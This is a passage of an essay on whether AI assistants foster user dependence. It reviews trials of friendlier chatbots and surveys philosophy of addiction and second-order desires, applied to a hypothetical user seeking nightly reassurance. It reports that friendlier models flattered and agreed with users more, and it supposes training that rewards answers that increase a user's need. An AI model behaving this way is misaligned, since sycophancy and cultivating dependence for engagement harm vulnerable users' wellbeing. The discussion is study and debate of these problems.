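| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose with all versions, slightly faster with friendlier ones |
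| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell with all versions, slightly faster with friendlier ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

Kirk and colleagues call the sadness about parting "separation distress" and use it as their main measure of wanting. Of all the versions, including the friendliest, people found the moderately friendly one (λ = 0.5) the most engaging, became most attached to it and were most inclined to seek AI companionship after using it. The researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as λ = 0.28, and that models had been growing friendlier each year.

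A month of friendliness had no discernible effect on loneliness, social connection, anxiety, depression or general well-being. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a friendly version, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. Those who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that talking about politics helped a little and talking about emotions had no effect, but people were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

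Memory, which Ibrahim and colleagues' assistants lacked, made little difference. People clearly noticed it, but it barely changed how attached they became.

### Is this the beginning of dependence?

The friendly versions' lead in engagingness fell from 11 points to 4, which overstates how much people's pleasure in them waned. About half of the fall came from people warming to the distant versions, by roughly 3.5 points over the month. The friendly versions lost only about 3 points out of 100 and remained more engaging than the distant ones to the end, so "liking it less" describes a small change.

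The measure of wanting is also weak. It is agreement with one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the assistant for good. People can feel sad that something is ending without feeling an urge to start it again. Robinson and Berridge describe a different kind of wanting, which comes in bursts when something triggers it. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that this wanting need not involve a conscious goal, so a weekly questionnaire may miss it altogether.

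Stated intentions are not behaviour either, and participants could not show that they wanted the assistant by using it more, because the study fixed their sessions and paid for them. The one test of behaviour came at the end, when the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye, which took extra time without extra pay. 44% did so, but the friendly versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the distant ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions.

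A more basic objection is that novelty fades in good relationships too. Someone may find her husband less exciting after ten years and yet miss him more when he is away. Kirk and colleagues reply that in a healthy relationship attachment deepens along with mutual understanding and brings benefits, whereas their participants felt less understood as the weeks passed and were no better off at the end. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Participants also came to feel less understood by the distant versions, and they still felt about 10 points better understood by the friendly ones. A month of assigned ten-minute chats is also a short time for anyone's mental health to improve.

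The researchers also grouped people by whether their liking for the assistant and their sadness at leaving it rose or fell. Both rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%, while 14% liked the assistant more without growing sadder to leave it. The remaining 23% liked the assistant less but grew sadder to leave it, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming. Friendliness produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, with rates of roughly 25% among users of the friendly versions and 21% among users of the distant ones. Because even slight declines in liking counted, the 23% figure is not an estimate of how many people were becoming dependent, though the difference between the groups does suggest that friendliness contributed.

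Emotional topics produced a larger gap between reliance and satisfaction than friendliness did. People who discussed their feelings rated the assistant 4 points less helpful than people who discussed politics, yet scored almost 9 points higher on reliance, and the difference in reliance grew. Part of that difference may come from the survey questions. Someone who has spent the week debating rail ownership has less reason to say yes when asked whether they wished they could discuss "problems or decisions" with the assistant or had acted on its advice.

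The result about future companionship matters most for preference shaping. The researchers assigned the versions at random, controlled for what people had intended beforehand, and found no significant effect a month after a single session. So repeated conversations with a friendly assistant probably did make people want AI companionship somewhat more. It is harder to say which feature was responsible, because the adjustment that made the model friendlier also made it much more likely to flatter users and agree with them.

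The trial also matters for training, because developers usually collect ratings after a single conversation, when the friendly versions had their largest lead. In ratings collected after a month, their lead would have been less than half as large. But repeating the ratings would not help with someone like Dana, whose ratings rise over time.

### Other trials of prolonged use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already run a trial of similar length. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and scored higher for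 emotional dependence and problematic use, even allowing for their earlier scores.

This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. A person whose month was going badly may have talked more for that reason. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Few participants were heavy users by any normal standard, with an average of 5.3 minutes a day and a maximum of 28. Their emotional dependence was also low at the start, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

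The effects of the assigned versions don't fully agree with the later trial. Among people who spent the same time on ChatGPT, those with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent on it than those who typed, and those given personal topics were less dependent than those who chose their own. But people spent about 40% longer with the engaging voice than with text, and comparing users with equal time leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping them talking. The results therefore may not mean that warmth and intimacy protect people.

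In a companion study of more ordinary use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in over 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. Most people's use was fairly neutral or practical, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. If dependence is concentrated in such a group, the average effect in a trial of the general population will understate the effect on that group.

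Some trials have found benefits, so a month without benefit in one trial doesn't prove that these products never satisfy anyone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness for a while, in one comparison about as well as talking to a stranger, and that students given a wellness companion for six weeks reported better well-being than students without one. But in another trial, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did, although those pairs had first met briefly in person.

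*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent trial, in which 625 regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with software blocking more than thirty of these tools. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Their mood and wider well-being did not change significantly. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an assistant.

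Two weeks after the block ended, participants who had given up AI for longer reported using it less than the one-day group did. ChatGPT records, which about half of the participants shared, showed no significant difference between the groups, so perhaps only people's impression of their use had changed. Neither measure showed the rebound that strong cravings might have caused. However, Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which would have excluded anyone who could not bear to.

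### Does heavy use count as an addiction?

Psychiatrists recognise few addictions that don't involve a drug. Vasiliu (2026) explains in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* that the current American diagnostic manual includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as needing more research, while the World Health Organization's classification includes both gambling and gaming. Neither includes a disorder of chatbot use. This is only weak evidence that no such disorder exists, because generative AI chatbots have been popular only since late 2022 and official recognition takes time.

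Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, say that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and impaired functioning. They find that research on chatbots has not provided this evidence. Long hours of use are not enough to show addiction. A programmer who works with an assistant all day may be able to stop whenever she likes and lose nothing but time, while someone who talks to one for an hour each night may have tried repeatedly to give it up. Wanting something more than one likes it would not be enough to show addiction either, since a person can do that and still live perfectly well.

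A few people do seem to meet the standards. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all modelled on a celebrity he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two sisterly characters and dropped romantic themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. The impairment was real, but such quick improvement while still using a chatbot would be unexpected in a severe addiction. His infatuation with the celebrity may have been the main problem.

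Surveys meant to measure addiction produce much larger numbers. In one survey of Chinese adolescents, 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later, and in a small survey of students in Zimbabwe, 33% showed addictive patterns. The accuracy of these figures depends on how well the questionnaires measure dependence and addiction.

Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that many questionnaires mix different things in one score. One combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". The first concerns control, the second affection, and the third might only mean that ChatGPT is good at finding information. Researchers also reuse scales designed for other purposes, and one study took seven questions from a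 fast-food addiction scale.

Most of these scales take their criteria from gambling, gaming or social media. If a researcher rewrites questions about social media addiction to mention chatbots, some people will score highly. Those scores cannot show that heavy chatbot use has the structure of an addiction, because the researcher assumed that it does when choosing the questions. The original scales are doubtful too. In *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior*, Maurage and Billieux (2026) found that social media addiction scales combine core signs of a problem with signs of harmless involvement, and that the signs of harmless involvement had little or no connection with psychological problems, poor sleep or dissatisfaction with life.

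The thresholds for AI addiction and dependence are often arbitrary. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* presents a scale that rates anyone in the top quarter of the sample as high, so about a quarter would score high even if nobody had a problem, though its developers say it is not a diagnostic tool. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* notes that the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off.

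Most of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed also questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether heavy chatbot use causes unhappiness or results from it. The survey of Chinese adolescents followed people over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. For those teenagers, at least, heavy use looks more like a way of coping with distress than a cause of it, and a clinician who treated only the chatbot use might miss the underlying distress.

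## What accounts of addiction imply about a dependent user's requests

In April, Dana shows no sign of being dependent on her assistant. Suppose that by June she asks it for reassurance most nights, usually after a quarrel or when her partner hasn't answered a message, and that the comfort wears off sooner each time. One night she asks again whether her partner still loves her.

Deciding whether addiction is a disease or a choice does not settle whether the assistant should honour Dana's request. It is a mistake to argue that if her dependence is a disease, the request comes from the disease and not from her, so the assistant need not honour it, or that if her dependence is a choice, the request is her own, so the assistant must honour it.

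### What a diagnosis leaves open

A person with a disease may still be able to make decisions about it. In *Problems of Control*, Craigie and Davies (2018) discuss an English court case about Ms X, a young woman with long-term anorexia and alcohol dependence. Under English law, a person lacks the capacity to make a decision if a disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate their decision. The judge found that Ms X lacked this capacity for decisions about her anorexia but had it for decisions about drinking. Medical experts had advised him that she chose when to drink more and when to drink less, and knew that drinking could kill her.

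Craigie and Davies doubt that courts treat anorexia and alcohol dependence consistently. In anorexia cases, judges have counted a compulsion not to eat as an inability to weigh information, even when the patient understood the risks. They could reason the same way about alcohol, so the judge may have been wrong about Ms X's drinking. Even so, he had to ask what she could do with the information relevant to each decision, because her diagnoses alone could not settle the matter. Gibson (2024), in *The Science and Moral Psychology of Addiction*, similarly argues that addiction impairs motivation and distorts thinking, and that we can establish this without deciding whether it is a disease.

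A person's lack of capacity also doesn't entitle us to ignore their request. If a man with advanced Alzheimer's disease asks for a cup of tea, a nurse will normally bring him one, because he would enjoy it and might be upset without it. She may not strictly be deferring to him, but his wish still matters. So even if Dana's request were a symptom, the assistant would need a reason to leave her without comfort.

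### When a voluntary request is not enough

The other half of the argument assumes that a request is the user's own if she could have refrained from making it. Henden (2013) questions this in *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice*, a discussion of whether heroin addicts can consent to medical trials that supply them with heroin. On his view, a choice is voluntary unless the person makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative. Someone who is unable to turn down a superb job still takes it voluntarily if she takes it for the pay and prestige. Someone who gives her money to a man she believes is armed does not act voluntarily, even if the robbery turns out to be a prank.

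Heroin trials mostly recruit people for whom other treatments have failed. Many of them may believe they can't give up heroin and can't go on buying it on the street. If they join a trial because it seems the only acceptable option left, Henden would not call their consent voluntary, even if they can resist heroin. He does not claim this is true of every addict. Henden and Bærøe (2015), in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, recommend deciding case by case.

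Dana may ask for reassurance because she likes it, or because she believes that nobody else would listen and that she couldn't get through the night without it. In the second case, her request is not voluntary in Henden's sense. Refusing her for that reason would be perverse, since it would take away the only option she finds acceptable. Henden suggests helping addicts gain confidence in their abilities and learn about their alternatives. For Dana, that might mean helping her call a friend.

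A voluntary request can also be a poor defence for the person who fulfils it. Suppose a café owner secretly adds something to his coffee that makes customers crave it without making them enjoy it more. Nobody forces a customer to return every morning, and she could go to plenty of other cafés. But the owner can't justify selling her the coffee just by pointing out that she wants it, because he created much of that desire for his own profit.

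### Addictive desires as strong appetites

The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu argue in *Addiction and Autonomy* (2006) that heroin addicts can consent to a doctor's prescribing them heroin, because an outside force removes a person's autonomy only if it is irresistible. Their later account, as summarised in the University at Buffalo's *Savulescu and Foddy* (2020), treats addictive desires as strong, regular appetites. On this account, we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them, or whether he uses drugs autonomously. They think we should therefore respect his choices as much as other people's.

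Savulescu (2010), in *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction*, argues that heroin and sugar both act on the brain's reward system and differ only in degree. He treats poor self-control as an ordinary human failing, and says nobody thinks that young men who drive recklessly have a disease. In a reply below the article, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong pointed out that a reckless driver who slows down doesn't suffer severe pain, shakes or delusions, as some addicts do in withdrawal. This is a good objection for heroin, because withdrawal can make refusing much harder. It is weaker in Dana's case, because a night without reassurance may be miserable but is unlikely to make her physically ill. Foddy and Savulescu's account may therefore fit her better than it fits the people they wrote it to describe.

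Foddy and Savulescu's standard for losing autonomy is very demanding, however. Taken literally, it implies that a woman who hands over her purse at gunpoint acts autonomously, because she could have refused. They could treat threats as a special case, but they would then concede that a force can undermine autonomy without being irresistible.

*Pleasure and Addiction* agrees that what an addict desires is irrelevant to his autonomy, but objects that dissatisfaction and repeated failures to quit are evidence that his will is not working properly. Foddy and Savulescu reply that people often make choices they regret, sometimes repeatedly. But unlike a smoker who regrets smoking and has never tried to stop, one who has tried and failed ten times has reason to doubt that her decisions control what she does. Dana has not tried to stop, so neither side can yet cite any failures.

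Foddy and Savulescu's view doesn't imply that anyone must supply what an addict wants. We usually respect someone's appetite for cake by letting her buy it, but a baker who closes early doesn't wrong her. An assistant is more obliged to help than the baker is, because its makers offer it as a service and, in Claude's case, want it to defer to users in small matters. It would therefore need a reason to refuse Dana, and on Foddy and Savulescu's view her dependence alone isn't enough.

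### Voluntary but impaired

Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013), in *Addiction*, agree that addicts choose to take drugs, but argue that people can also choose to do something compulsive. They point to how clinicians treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. A patient who fears contamination from dogs may be told to pat one and then wait before washing her hands. Over many sessions she waits longer and the urge weakens. She could hardly follow these instructions if the urge were irresistible, yet clinicians still call her washing compulsive. They look for three signs:

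- particular situations, places or people regularly trigger the behaviour;
- the person feels driven to do it, often in spite of herself;
- when she sincerely tries to hold back, she finds it increasingly difficult.

Henden and colleagues explain compulsion by distinguishing fast, automatic responses to one's surroundings from slower reasoning that takes effort. A drinker may judge that he should go home but not make enough effort to override his automatic response to the bar. Or that response may draw his attention so strongly to drinking that he never seriously considers the downsides, in which case he may feel no conflict. In both cases he could refuse a drink, but it would take him much more effort than someone without an addiction would need.

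If Henden and colleagues are right, Dana could have impaired control even though she is content. But their account is hardest to test in cases like hers, because someone who overlooks her long-term goals can look just like someone who has given them up. They say that compulsive behaviour depends on an entrenched response to certain triggers, so one could check whether Dana also asks for reassurance on quiet evenings. If she asks only after quarrels, that would be weak evidence of compulsion, since most people want comfort after a quarrel.

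Impairment may also come and go. *Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent* (2015) argues that addiction impairs autonomy only in certain circumstances, and that addicts can therefore consent to treatment that involves drugs. Dana might be perfectly able to decide on a Sunday morning how she wants the assistant to treat her, but much less able at midnight after a quarrel.

Henden's (2023) explanation in *Addiction and autonomy* fits reassurance particularly well. He argues that when addicts keep taking a drug to relieve distress that returns as the drug wears off, their emotions become so tied to it that they lose interest in other things they used to value and find it hard to imagine living without it.

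Henden interviewed a recovering alcoholic he calls John, whose employer had threatened to dismiss him and whose doctor had warned that drinking would probably kill him. John knew this when he left rehab, but it seemed "dim, distant, blurry", and he bought a litre of vodka. He later lost his job and was temporarily unable to use his legs. When interviewed, he had been sober for eleven years and found life much better. Henden thinks John may have drunk willingly, but that his autonomy was still impaired because he couldn't truly want a different life. One man's recollections can't show how common this is, and Henden limits his argument to severe addiction. But if Dana's worry returns sooner after each comforting answer, the answers may be helping to produce her next request.

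### Different people, different reasons

In *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, the philosopher Hanna Pickard (2026) asks why people keep using drugs when it severely harms them. She argues that some do so partly because they think of themselves as addicts. This identity can be valuable to them, and it comes with an expectation that they will use drugs. Giving up drugs would leave them unsure who they were.

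Pickard supports this with the psychologist Robert West's informal study of long-term smokers who had stopped that week. Half of them already called themselves ex-smokers. Six months later, half of that group were still not smoking, while everyone who had called themselves a smoker had started again. The people who called themselves ex-smokers may have had better prospects from the start, but Pickard says larger studies also link a non-addict identity with continued abstinence.

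Pickard doesn't think identity explains every addiction. Her earlier *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction* (2017) lists other things people get from drugs, including pleasure, easier company and relief from distress. Dana's request could likewise have several explanations. She may want relief from anxiety, or she may be putting off a decision about the relationship. She may even have come to see herself as someone who can't judge the relationship without help, in which case a nightly verdict from the assistant would confirm that view. Her dependence alone doesn't show which of these the assistant is responding to.

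### Control, blame and supply

People who argue over whether addiction is a disease or a choice often treat three questions as one: whether the user could do otherwise, whether she is to blame, and whether her supplier may keep supplying her.

Pickard separates control from blame, drawing on her work in a therapeutic community with patients who harmed themselves and others. Staff held patients responsible for what they did and told them frankly about its effects, but treated them with compassion and didn't blame them. People try to change only what they believe they can change, so staff had to treat patients as able to choose. Blame tended to make patients feel worthless and give up hope. For Pickard, a patient's control depends on what she can do, and other people can choose whether to respond with blame. Dana may have a good deal of control over her requests, and asking for comfort isn't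 blameworthy.

Whether someone may supply an addict is a further question. In *An ethical defense of safer supply*, Krieger (2026) defends doctors who prescribe patients the drug they are addicted to. In trials, patients who received heroin under supervision did better than those on methadone or morphine in several respects, including their health and their use of street drugs. Krieger's strict conditions require the doctor to diagnose an addiction, weigh the risks and benefits, prescribe the drug only when other treatments have failed, and then watch for rising doses and for patients selling the drug.

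Under these conditions, a doctor may give heroin to a patient whose control is badly impaired, but not to a healthy adult who freely asks for some out of curiosity. This is almost the reverse of what the tempting argument would lead us to expect. Control still matters, because the patient has to be able to consent and because loss of control makes some harms more likely, but it doesn't settle whether the doctor may supply the drug. Blame matters even less. Some critics object that such programmes protect drug users from consequences they deserve, and Krieger replies that the drug use these programmes support is not immoral. The objection doesn't apply to Dana in any case, since she clearly doesn't deserve a sleepless night.

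The supplier's own part in the problem matters too. Suppose Dana asks three people for reassurance, with the same degree of control each time. The first is a stranger on a train, who may comfort her or decline. The second is her doctor, who has taken on a duty of care and should consider whether comforting her every night is making her worse. The third runs a paid advice line and has trained his staff to give the answers that bring callers back, which has made Dana more anxious to call. He owes her more than the stranger does because he helped cause her difficulty and profits from it. Since Dana is the same in all three cases, neither her control nor her blamelessness can explain the difference.

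If the reassurance harms Dana, he can't excuse it by saying that she could get the same comfort from another advice line. In an example Krieger discusses, someone who sells a gun to a murderer is complicit even if the murderer could easily have bought another. The comparison works only if the reassurance does harm her.

A better reply is that businesses make people want things all the time. A café owner who learns to make better coffee makes his customers want it more, and they have no complaint. But those customers enjoy the coffee more and can tell why they keep coming back, whereas the owner with the secret additive gives his customers only a stronger craving and hides the cause from them. An assistant's maker could resemble either owner. The friendlier assistants in Kirk and colleagues' trial resembled each in part. They were more engaging, but they also increased people's interest in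 AI companionship without measurable benefit to their well-being.

In Dana's case nobody at the company planned the effect, so the company is less to blame than the owner of the advice line. Once the company learns what its training has done, it no longer has that excuse, and it should stop rewarding the answers that increase her need, whether or not she can stop asking. But it shouldn't simply cut her off, just as the café owner shouldn't remove his additive overnight and leave his customers wondering why they feel ill.

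### Dana's next request

Dana's repeated failure to keep a resolution to leave the question until morning would be better evidence of impaired control than her asking every night. So would increasing difficulty holding back, or answers that each calmed her for less time than the last. If she had stopped talking to her friends about the relationship, that would also be a bad sign. Asking every night, high ratings and a preference for comfort over criticism would not by themselves show that her control is impaired. The assistant may be able to see when and how often she asks, but it will learn about broken resolutions only if she mentions them, so it could ask her about them.

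None of these philosophers was writing about AI assistants, so we can only infer what they would have one do tonight. Foddy and Savulescu would probably have the assistant reassure her, as it would anyone else, and offer to help her ask less often if she wanted that. Henden and colleagues would have more reason to want the assistant to make it easier for her to hold back. It might ask what set off the worry and suggest leaving the question for an hour, while accepting that the decision is hers. If she waited, that would show she could wait tonight, but not how much effort it took.

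On Henden's later account, the assistant should be more wary of the reassurance itself. It could help Dana calm down without giving another verdict on her partner's feelings, since the effect of a verdict wears off. On Pickard's approach, the assistant would find out what the reassurance does for Dana and tell her frankly, without blame, what the pattern seems to be doing. Staff in the therapeutic community could be this direct partly because patients had joined a programme meant to help them change. Dana has not joined one, so the assistant should be more tentative.

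Whichever account is right, the assistant can comfort her truthfully. It can tell her that anyone would be upset by an evening like hers, but it can't know whether her partner loves her and shouldn't claim to. An outright refusal might send her to a more flattering product, much as refusing a prescription can send a heroin addict back to street dealers. That risk is a reason to keep talking to her, but not to flatter her as the other product would.

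The accounts would conflict more sharply if Dana heard all this and said she was happy with things as they were. Foddy and Savulescu would see no special reason to doubt her. Henden would want to know whether she could still imagine an evening without the assistant, and whether she had ever decided to rely on it or had only stopped wanting anything else.

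## Second-order desires as a test of which wants to honour

Suppose Dana wants reassurance tonight but wishes she could leave the question alone. That wish is a desire about one of her own desires. Harry Frankfurt built a theory of free will on such attitudes in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted with a critical essay by Gary Watson in *Free Will*, Watson, 1982). The theory suggests that an assistant could honour the wants a user wants to act on, without first deciding whether she is ill or how hard it would be for her to stop.

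### Frankfurt's terms

- **First-order desire.** A desire to do something or not to do it, such as a desire to smoke. A person can have one without noticing it, or while wanting something else more.
- **Will.** The first-order desire that actually moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. If a smoker firmly intends to refuse a cigarette and then lights it, her will was to smoke, whatever she intended.
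- **Second-order desire.** A desire to have, or not to have, a particular first-order desire.
- **Second-order volition.** A desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will.

Frankfurt separates second-order desires from second-order volitions with the example of a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. The doctor wants to feel a real inclination to take it, but he does not want to take it, and he may even arrange things so that he can't. He therefore has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. He may not yet have any desire for the drug itself, so giving it to him might not satisfy any desire he has.

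By contrast, someone who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work must already have some desire to concentrate, because he hopes to act on it. Whether he gets what he hopes for depends on what he does when he sits down at his desk.

For Frankfurt, second-order volitions make someone a person. He calls a creature without them a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults may sometimes act like them. A wanton can be clever about getting what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act. Second-order volitions needn't be moral or even well considered, and people often satisfy them without effort. Someone who wants to be kind and is naturally kind may never think about it.

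### Three addicts

Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same physical condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to overcome it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him to act. Both desires are literally his, but by siding with the desire to refrain, he makes it more truly his own and withdraws from the other. He can therefore meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug.

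The wanton addict may feel the same conflict but does not care how it turns out. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade, he would do what he could to renew it.

None of the three has free will in Frankfurt's sense, which is the freedom to have the will one wants. Sider restates this in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* as the condition that a person's will is free only if she would have had a different will had she wanted it. The willing addict fails this condition because he would have taken the drug even if he had wanted to abstain. But Frankfurt thinks he takes it "freely and of his own free will", since his craving moves him partly because he wants it to.

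| Addict | Does he want the craving to move him? | Is his will free? | Is he responsible for taking the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | No | No | Apparently not, since he acts against his will |
| Wanton | He has no view | No | Frankfurt does not say |
| Willing | Yes | No | He may be |

The philosopher Greenspan suggests an answer for some wantons by comparing a smoker with a cat. A smoker who has never cared whether she smokes is still responsible for smoking because, unlike the cat, she has a general ability to reflect on her desires and control herself accordingly.

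Researchers on both sides of the debate over whether addiction is a disease deny that cravings are literally irresistible, so few real addicts match Frankfurt's descriptions exactly. This mismatch makes his verdicts on responsibility hard to apply. It matters less for deciding which desires to defer to, because people differ in how they regard their cravings, however strong.

### From free will to deference

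The proposal that an assistant should honour a want when the user wants to be moved by it extends Frankfurt's theory. He was explaining what persons are and what it means for their wills to be free, and he did not say how anyone should respond to an addict's requests. The extension is natural because respecting autonomy seems to require acting on preferences that are the user's own, and Frankfurt offers an account of what makes a desire one's own. The standard is also the user's, so the assistant doesn't have to judge what would be good for her.

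If a smoker who endorses his desire to smoke asks an assistant at midnight which nearby shop still sells cigarettes, the assistant should tell him, even if he could not give up smoking. A stricter rule might also require that his will be free. The assistant would then have to work out what he would do if he wanted to stop, though he has never wanted to. The stricter rule would also discount some of people's deepest attachments. A father may be unable to stop caring about his daughter, but that is no reason to ignore what he asks for on her behalf.

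If the unwilling smoker asks where to buy cigarettes, the want to honour is his desire to abstain. This doesn't settle how the assistant should honour it. It could remind him that he is trying to stop, ask whether he is sure, or decline to answer, although he could easily find the shop on a map. If he replies, "I know, tell me anyway", he may have changed his mind about smoking tonight, or he may be losing the struggle again. Frankfurt's definitions distinguish these cases, but the assistant can't tell from the reply which one it is facing.

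The rule does not cover the wanton smoker, who has no view about whether his desire to smoke should move him. This is a serious gap, because most people are in his position about most of their requests. Hardly anyone who asks for a distance in kilometres has considered whether she wants to be moved by her desire to know it, so an assistant that waited for second-order volitions could help with very little.

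The obvious repair is to honour any want that the user does not object to having, but this fails to separate users who have embraced a habit from users who have never thought about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes strict coherence accounts of autonomy, on which an addict is autonomous if she has no objection to her addiction or to what it makes her do. The wanton has no objection either, so the assistant would treat both alike. That is harmless for a preference for kilometres, but if the assistant itself encourages the habit, the assistant's maker would benefit whenever users failed to reflect.

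The test also has a gap when a user's second-order desires conflict. Dana may want to be someone who faces facts, and also someone who trusts the person she lives with. Frankfurt says that such a conflict, if unresolved, may leave a person without any second-order volition, in which case Dana would have no settled view for the assistant to follow.

An assistant could try to fill either gap by asking. *Recommended Selves* (2026), which applies Frankfurt's ideas to recommendation algorithms, points out that we aren't born with second-order desires but define them over our lives. Asking Dana whether she wants to want reassurance might therefore create the attitude that the assistant then honours. This need not be bad, since friends help us form such attitudes all the time, but the assistant would be doing more than finding out what she wanted.

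### Where does endorsement stop?

If a desire is Dana's own only when she has a second-order desire in its favour, we can ask what makes the second-order desire her own. Suppose she wants reassurance, wants not to be moved by this want, and also dislikes the severe side of herself that disapproves of wanting reassurance. We now need a third-order desire to settle which desire is her own, and perhaps a fourth to support the third.

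Frankfurt saw this problem in 1971 and replied that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with a desire. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to work can properly say that the question of whether he wants to want this does not arise. His commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so he need not form a desire at each of them.

Watson thinks this reply either fails or gives up the theory. If being decisive just means refusing to consider higher-order desires, it is arbitrary. If the commitment itself makes the desire the person's own, the theory doesn't need orders of desire. He adds that someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them won.

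In later essays Frankfurt relied more on wholeheartedness, which Greenspan explains as the absence of unresolved conflict at the higher level. For a time Frankfurt described identification as a decision. One objection, made in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that he never analysed what such a decision consists in, and certainly not in terms of desires. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992) he turned to satisfaction, by which he meant having no interest in changing one's desires. Satisfaction stops the regress more neatly than a decision does, because it is just the absence of any push for change and not a further attitude that would itself need endorsement.

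People can also easily come to be at peace with a want by giving up their resistance to it. Greenspan describes trying to stop smoking while writing papers. In one version, she plans to abstain and then gives in when she can't concentrate. In another, after too many defeats, she decides beforehand that she simply needs to smoke while she writes. The decision ends the conflict, but perhaps only because she has stopped thinking about the harm. An assistant that honoured every want a user was at peace with would treat this surrender as endorsement.

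Frankfurt could reply that a defeated smoker isn't really satisfied, because she would welcome a painless way to stop. That is probably true of many smokers. The willing addict, by contrast, would try to restore his craving if it faded. An assistant might therefore ask Dana how she would feel if, a month from now, she no longer needed reassurance at night. If she would be relieved, she has not fully endorsed the need, though she may have if she would miss it.

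In practice, the regress may not be much of a problem for an assistant. Few people have third-order desires about their bedtime habits, and the assistant could stop asking once a user's answers stopped changing. But if a second-order desire is only one more desire, it is still unclear why the assistant should side with it.

### Values and plans instead

Watson answers that desires have authority when they come from a person's values. In *Free Agency*, his essay in the same volume, he gives the example of a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees no value at all in drowning the child, rather than a small value that other considerations outweigh. A losing squash player who wants to smash his opponent's face with his racquet likewise sees no value in doing so.

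For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. She acts freely when these values determine what she does. They have authority because they make up the point of view from which she judges everything else. She can reject one value only by appealing to others, and if she rejected them all she would have no point of view left. Watson also thinks that people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires should move them, and that their second-order volitions follow from the answer.

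This would make an assistant's job easier. Dana could answer "What matters most to you in this relationship?", whereas "Which of your desires would you like to be moved by?" might only puzzle her.

But her answer could mislead. Watson admits that a strong desire can temporarily colour a person's judgment, so that a smoker in the middle of a craving sincerely thinks a cigarette is worth having. Upbringing can have a longer-lasting effect. In another of his examples, someone feels averse to divorce and may call it "wicked", although she sees no justification for staying married. Watson says this aversion comes from her upbringing and is not one of her values. An assistant that went by her words would probably record it as one.

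Second-order desires can have the same fault. A lecturer at Pomona College asks students to think of someone who would be more free if he acted on the first-order desires he wishes he didn't have. A plausible example is a man whose family taught him to be ashamed of his attraction to other men. He wants not to be moved by that attraction, so a simple version of Frankfurt's rule would have the assistant side with his shame. Watson's account avoids this result if the man, thinking coolly, sees nothing wrong with his attraction, but not if he sincerely believes it is wrong.

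Values may also be too demanding a standard. Someone can happily spend an evening watching television she considers rubbish, and an assistant that honoured only what she valued most would hesitate to recommend another episode. A defender of Watson could say that she values rest. She may, but if any enjoyable activity counts as rest, valuing something differs little from wanting it.

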